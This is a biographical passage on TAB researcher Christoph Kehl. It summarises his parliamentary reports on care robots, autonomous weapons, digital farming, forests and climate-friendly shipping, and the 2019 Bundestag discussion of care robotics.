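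TAB's four-page summary, *Robotik in der Pflege* (2018), recommends that the care insurance add robots of proven value to its list of aids, so that they do not remain a privilege of the better-off. It also suggests a right of veto, so that people could insist on human help. In the full report, Kehl adds adequate staffing ratios. These matter most for his own test of good care, because without them nothing prevents a home from using the time robots save to cut jobs.

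The last group of options concerns public debate. Kehl thought that people were discussing care robots separately from care reform, and mostly as science fiction. He wanted politicians, insurers, residents and their families to discuss how they wish to grow old, with robots as one possibility among several.

### The discussion of 20 February 2019

The research committee held such a discussion in the Bundestag eight months after parliament printed the report. Kehl gave the introduction. *Robotik in der Pflege* (Graf, Hülsken-Giesler and colleagues, 2019) contains short abstracts of the speakers' positions.

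Graf made the engineers' case modestly. She said that talk of "care robots" as the answer to the staff shortage mixed up very different machines, and that those with complex behaviour and extensive physical contact still belonged in research. But some robots, she added, had already proved useful in practice, and people accepted them. These now needed larger trials that measured costs, workload and job satisfaction. Care homes could not pay for the trials themselves, so she asked for public money.

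Alexander Huhn of the Catholic charity Caritas described one such plan. In his Alpine district of Garmisch-Partenkirchen, about 15 per cent of the posts in care homes were vacant. Caritas and the German Aerospace Center planned to test two robots for one week each quarter over five years, starting in August 2019. The robots, a wheelchair with a robotic arm and a humanoid called Justin, were originally built for space travel. A preliminary survey had found strong support, but it covered only seven carers and five patients. Huhn complained that public funding focused too much on technology and that research on the effects on patients and carers was lacking.

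Anna Grohmann of Wolfsburg AG presented the robot seal Paro and wrote that it had proved itself in practice thousands of times around the world. Widespread use shows that care homes like Paro, but only a controlled trial can show whether residents benefit more from it than from a soft toy or a visitor. Kehl had found such evidence lacking a year earlier.

The nursing scientist Hülsken-Giesler opposed confining robots to logistics because that would waste their potential. He wanted robots to support the relationship between carer and resident, with the resident's consent, but warned that it was unproven whether they would save time and that alternatives should still be considered. Bettina-Johanna Krings of ITAS worried more about how technology changes people's idea of care. Planning and documentation software had already encouraged care homes to value what they could measure.

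The ethicist Oliver Bendel thought that well-designed robots tend to strengthen residents' personal independence but weaken their control over their data. He pointed out that carers could also come under surveillance and lose some freedom in their work. His most practical proposal was an advance directive in which people state whether robots may operate on, treat or care for them. This would partly solve the problem of consent in dementia, because people would decide while they still could. But someone who signs at 65 cannot know what robots will be like when she is 85, or how she will feel about them.

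Peter Tackenberg of the nurses' association DBfK demanded a moratorium on robots in personal care. He said politicians should first improve staffing, pay and training, since otherwise new machines would only add to the burden. Graf wanted robots in care homes so that researchers could find out what they do, but Tackenberg wanted the homes to function properly first. He was right that a trial in an understaffed home may reveal more about the understaffing than about the robot. But a general moratorium would also have delayed the evidence that both sides lacked.

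Christine Weiß of VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik estimated current federal funding for care robotics at 8 to 10 million euros. In November 2018 the research ministry had announced a new programme of about 20 million euros for three-year projects starting in 2020. It included a separate project to evaluate the robots from a nursing science perspective. This is close to what Kehl had recommended, although the timing alone does not prove that his report led to it.

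### Care robots and newer AI

AI has since removed one of the obstacles Kehl described. In 2018, robots could reproduce speech and gestures fairly well but regularly misunderstood what people said or felt. Today's language models follow ordinary conversation well, so it is much easier to build a machine that chats, gives reminders and entertains. Physical care has gained less, because a person in pain may pull away or change her mind, which makes her far harder to handle than a factory component.

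Better conversation does not meet Kehl's other conditions either. It does not enable a resident with advanced dementia to give informed consent, or help an injured resident prove who was at fault for an accident. It may even make Kehl's worry about staffing more serious. Few managers could have presented the robots of 2018 as company for lonely residents, but a robot that talks well gives them a more plausible excuse for leaving a post unfilled.

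## Weapons, farming and climate: his other reports and present role

In 2017, as Kehl's work on care robots was ending, the research committee asked TAB to study autonomous weapon systems. Reinhard Grünwald managed the project and Kehl co-wrote the report. The Bundestag's printed version, *Autonome Waffensysteme*, is dated 21 October 2020.

For *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), Grünwald and Kehl again relied on commissioned opinions. Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud wrote about the technology, and a team from Hamburg's peace research institute wrote about security and arms control. Bernhard Koch and Bernhard Rinke, from an institute for theology and peace, wrote about ethics. Grünwald and Kehl do not say which of them wrote which chapter.

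### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that only a free and rational being that gives itself moral laws is autonomous, and no weapon comes close to that. Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it does its job without outside help. Taken literally, their definition includes a landmine, which explodes when enough weight presses on it. Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s, is harder to classify. It searches an area for enemy radar signals, flies into their source and explodes. Many experts call it "automated" because it follows a fairly rigid program.

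In 2012, the US Department of Defense proposed distinguishing autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and attack targets without further human intervention, from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a human operator has selected. Grünwald and Kehl find this distinction unconvincing, because such a semi-autonomous weapon would have all the technical abilities it needs to work alone. It is also unclear who counts as the operator, since even the programmer who chooses the data from which a weapon learns to recognise targets might qualify.

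Grünwald and Kehl therefore describe an autonomous weapon system, without strictly defining it, as one that carries out its tasks with little or no human control and can respond purposefully to unforeseen events in a complex, changing environment. No weapon met this description in 2020, although Harpy arguably already met the American definition. They argue that their analysis needs no strict definition. That is reasonable for the ethical questions, but a ban needs one, and they observe that governments tend to favour definitions that suit their negotiating positions.

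At least 30 countries had advanced combat drones by then, and ten had used them to attack, but people normally still released the weapons by remote control. Air defence was more automated. Once switched on, systems such as Germany's MANTIS could in principle find, classify and shoot down small, fast targets without human help.

### Military advantages and the "flash war"

Autonomous weapons appeal to armed forces because they need no radio link, which is especially useful under water, and don't have to wait for a human to react. They could therefore fight in places that remote-controlled drones cannot reach, or form swarms that attack one target from many sides.

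Speed is also one of the main dangers. If weapons on both sides react to each other faster than people can follow, a crisis could escalate into an unintended war, a "flash war". Nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, could also weaken, because autonomous weapons might secretly follow an enemy's nuclear submarines and destroy them on command. Even the fear that a rival was working on this could undermine stability, according to TAB's four-page summary *Autonomous weapon systems* (2020).

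Governments might also use force more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. Grünwald and Kehl think this argument is most convincing for conflicts like the drone campaigns in Afghanistan and Somalia. An equally strong opponent could retaliate, which gives a government good reason to hesitate. Their analysis is based on scenarios, and they admit that the properties of future weapons are still speculative. They also point out that low-tech countermeasures, such as inflatable decoys or nets to catch small flying weapons, could be very effective.

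### Could such a weapon obey the law?

International humanitarian law allows attacks only on military targets. It also forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and requires attackers to choose the least harmful means available. Grünwald and Kehl think machines could most easily meet the last requirement.

To identify lawful targets, an autonomous weapon would have to do more than recognise soldiers. It must not attack those who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, so it would have to infer people's intentions from words, gestures and emotional signals. Judging proportionality is even harder, because it means weighing human lives against military gain, and the two have no common measure. Supporters reply that machines feel neither anger nor fear and need not shoot first to protect themselves, so using them might lead to fewer war crimes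 than using soldiers. Grünwald and Kehl accept that this is possible in theory, but write that the technology of the time was nowhere near good enough.

One of their reasons has since become weaker. They doubted that software would know enough about the world, or understand human behaviour well enough, in the foreseeable future. General-purpose AI models now have very broad knowledge and interpret everyday behaviour fairly well, but this does not mean they can recognise a surrender through smoke while an enemy is trying to deceive their sensors. There is also still no measure for comparing lives with military gains, and better software cannot supply one.

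### Dignity and responsibility

The most distinctively German part of the study is about human dignity, which the constitution places above everything else. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court held that if the state shot down a hijacked aircraft to save people on the ground, it would treat the innocent passengers as mere objects, even if they were almost certain to die anyway. Grünwald and Kehl conclude that, at a minimum, anyone who kills in war should recognise that the victim is a human being. A machine cannot do this, because it can classify a shape as human without understanding what that means.

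The philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves object that long-range weapons do not involve such recognition either, so the argument would condemn almost every modern weapon. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thinks that whether a weapon violates dignity depends on what its victims suffer, such as constant fear of an unpredictable attack. On this view, how an army uses a weapon matters more than whether the weapon is autonomous.

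These are strong objections, but a soldier ordered to fire a missile at a distant target can still refuse. The philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus bases his case on this, arguing that someone should always be able to decide against killing. Grünwald and Kehl consider the dignity argument plausible, but admit that it persuades only people who share its moral assumptions.

Responsibility raises a similar problem. Under German law, a commander is criminally liable for a war crime caused by an autonomous weapon only if he intended it or was negligent, which becomes harder to prove as weapons become more autonomous. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but they would have to prove a defect in a complicated, secret machine. Grünwald and Kehl think lawmakers could close this gap by making whoever deploys the weapon liable regardless of fault, much as Kehl had proposed for care homes. A tamper-proof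 recorder could help investigators reconstruct what happened.

Such a rule would settle who is legally responsible, but it could not make an innocent commander morally guilty. The philosopher Robert Sparrow fears that killing would then resemble a natural disaster, with nobody having to live with the decision. Vincent Müller denies that this gap in responsibility is enough to rule out the weapons.

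The ethics chapter ends with an unusually clear verdict for a TAB report. TAB sees the incalculable risks as a reason not to use these weapons. It adds that even a possible violation of human dignity should be reason enough for the German government not to develop or use them and to work for an international ban. Grünwald and Kehl also caution that ethics is not a licensing authority and that its judgements always depend on premises. The verdict is missing from both the report's opening summary and the four-page version, so a busy member of parliament could easily have missed it.

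### What Germany could do

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where decisions must be unanimous. By November 2018, 28 states supported a ban, while others thought existing law was sufficient. Germany and France proposed a political declaration, followed by a code of conduct. Grünwald and Kehl advise Germany to continue this work, although they say the proposal expresses little more than the minimum states already agreed on. They also warn that the weapons may spread while talks continue.

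Germany could also join a smaller group of willing states, as happened with the treaty against anti-personnel mines. But a treaty without the leading military powers would achieve little. China, Russia and the United States, for example, have not joined the ban on cluster munitions. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a permitted weapon and a forbidden one may differ only in their software.

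The most far-reaching option is for Germany to renounce autonomous weapons on its own, in a binding and verifiable way. Grünwald and Kehl hope other countries would follow, but offer little evidence for this. Still, Germany would not need anyone else's agreement, either for this or for some of the softer measures the two list, such as export controls and the disclosure of stocks.

As of late 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, although the talks have reached the stage of draft wording. In 2023 the CCW states asked their expert group to formulate elements of a possible agreement, binding or not, in time for the review conference of November 2026. The UN General Assembly, which does not need unanimity, voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold separate consultations in New York.

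The report reached a wider public than most parliamentary papers. TAB's *Rückblick Digitaler Salon* lists press coverage up to 2024, including *Spiegel* and two interviews with Grünwald. Kehl's part in the study is therefore less visible than his part in the care project, which he led alone.

### Digital farming

Kehl's next large study, written with Rolf Meyer and Saskia Steiger, was about farming and appeared in two parts in September 2021. The first part deals with individual technologies and the second with what happens when farmers connect them. The Bundestag printed the second part in February 2022 as *Digitalisierung der Landwirtschaft*.

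Robots were more widely used in livestock farming than in care homes. Kehl, Meyer and Steiger (2021) report in *Digitalisierung der Landwirtschaft* that many livestock farmers already used them for milking and feeding. Automatic steering was standard in the fields, and sensors let machines adjust fertiliser to each part of a field. TAB's summary of the first part, also titled *Digitalisierung der Landwirtschaft* (2021), describes growing automation in crop and livestock farming, up to machines that work autonomously.

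But these machines mostly worked separately. Supporters of "Agriculture 4.0" want to connect them with each other and with seed producers, food companies and shops, so that data can follow a product from seed to plate. Kehl and colleagues saw obstacles such as poor rural broadband and data formats that differ between manufacturers. A farm is also harder to control than a factory, because it involves living things, changing weather and uneven soil.

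The expected environmental benefits vary widely. Grain farmers using sensor-controlled nitrogen fertilising could expect to use about 10 per cent less fertiliser and harvest up to 5 per cent more. Sensors that detect green plants on bare soil had cut weedkiller use by about 40 per cent on average, but results differed greatly, and the method works only before the crop comes up. Newer systems can tell weeds from crops and were expected to save up to 90 per cent.

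Kehl and colleagues treat such figures cautiously because most come from field trials or models, and hardly any research had measured the effects on ordinary farms. Their analysis also leaves out the energy and materials needed to make and run the equipment, so it cannot show whether digital farming is better for the environment overall.

### Who controls the data, and who can afford the machines

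The most political part of the study is about data. Farmers increasingly use farm management software to plan their work and keep the required records. Almost all providers now store the data on their own or rented servers rather than on a computer at the farm, which lets them combine data from many farms and sell better advice. A platform becomes more useful as more farmers join, which attracts more farmers and may eventually leave one company in control of the market.

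No German or European law set a general rule on who owned data, although farmers often speak of owning theirs. In practice, whoever had access to data could use it, subject to contracts and a few special rules, such as those on trade secrets. Some providers promised farmers control, others claimed extensive rights to anonymised data, and some did not explain what they did with the data. Providers could also change their terms later, and farmers usually had little bargaining power.

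This finding now needs updating. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected machines the right to access the data their machines generate and to share it with other companies. This strengthens farmers' position in relation to tractor manufacturers, but large platforms are still attractive, so the danger of a monopoly remains.

Digital technology may also favour farms that are already big. The summary of the second part of TAB's *Digitalisierung der Landwirtschaft* (2021) attributes this to economies of scale and to thresholds below which an investment does not pay. A sensor system costs much the same on a small farm as on a large one, but the large farm can spread the price over many more hectares. Kehl and colleagues include access to the technology among the areas where politicians should act. Contractors who bring their own machines could help, but they would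 be another party with an interest in the farm's data.

### Work, building, forests and ships

Kehl's other reports show how varied the subjects are that TAB's researchers have to cover. TAB lists a 2017 summary he wrote with F. Börner and L. Nierling on the opportunities and risks of mobile and digital communication at work. In 2022 he published another, with M. Achternbosch and Christoph Revermann, on new technologies, processes and products in the construction industry.

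Since then he has written mostly about the environment. He and Pauline Riousset studied how to increase the use of recycled materials, using plastic packaging, electrical appliances and building materials as examples. According to TAB (2026), the main finding was that a circular economy needs a well-chosen combination of regulation, economic incentives and cooperation. This is sensible but so general that every party could accept it and still disagree about which combination to use.

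The 2024 study of forests, again with Revermann, examines how they can withstand drought, storms and pests. Its main finding is that owners can make forests more adaptable through how they plant and manage them. It also covers the technology available for this and the economic consequences.

His most recent large report, TAB report 216, is about climate-friendly shipping. He wrote it with Christine Milchram and F. Jasper, and TAB's *Dr. Christine Milchram* gives 2026 as the year of publication. The three regard e-fuels, synthetic fuels made with electricity, as a central option. Better hulls and wind propulsion would reduce ships' fuel use and so lower their running costs. German shipyards and their suppliers could profit from the change, so members of parliament have both industrial and environmental reasons to support it.

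### Foresight work and present post

Kehl is also one of seven authors of TAB's foresight reports, which are meant to identify weaknesses in Germany's infrastructure before a crisis exposes them. The 2024 report covers energy, farming and food, and transport. Three more followed in September 2025, on education and research, health, and water. The reports list their authors alphabetically, so Kehl's share of the work is unclear.

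After each round, the rapporteur group chooses one subject for closer study. Experts then assess its weak points and develop scenarios up to 2050. The first subject was water management in farming. The resulting dossier, from autumn 2025, recommends efficient irrigation, new ways of farming and closed production systems. The second is cybersecurity in research. Extreme weather and cyberattacks recur throughout the foresight reports. They are connected because digital systems that help farmers or water companies cope with a changing climate also give attackers more targets.

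Outside TAB's own series, Kehl has written short entries, signed "CK", for a technology monitoring project for the Austrian parliament. He also co-wrote a 2021 article about his own profession, policy advice, in the journal *Sustainability* with Steffen Albrecht, Riousset and Arnold Sauter.

In April 2025 ITAS listed Kehl as a research associate at TAB. His title may have changed since, but the shipping report shows that he was still publishing for the office in 2026. TAB's current projects include studies of AI in education, military uses of quantum technology, and devices that connect electronics to the nervous system. The last of these would suit Kehl, who co-wrote the 2016 report on humans and machines, but TAB's activity report does not name the staff on each project.
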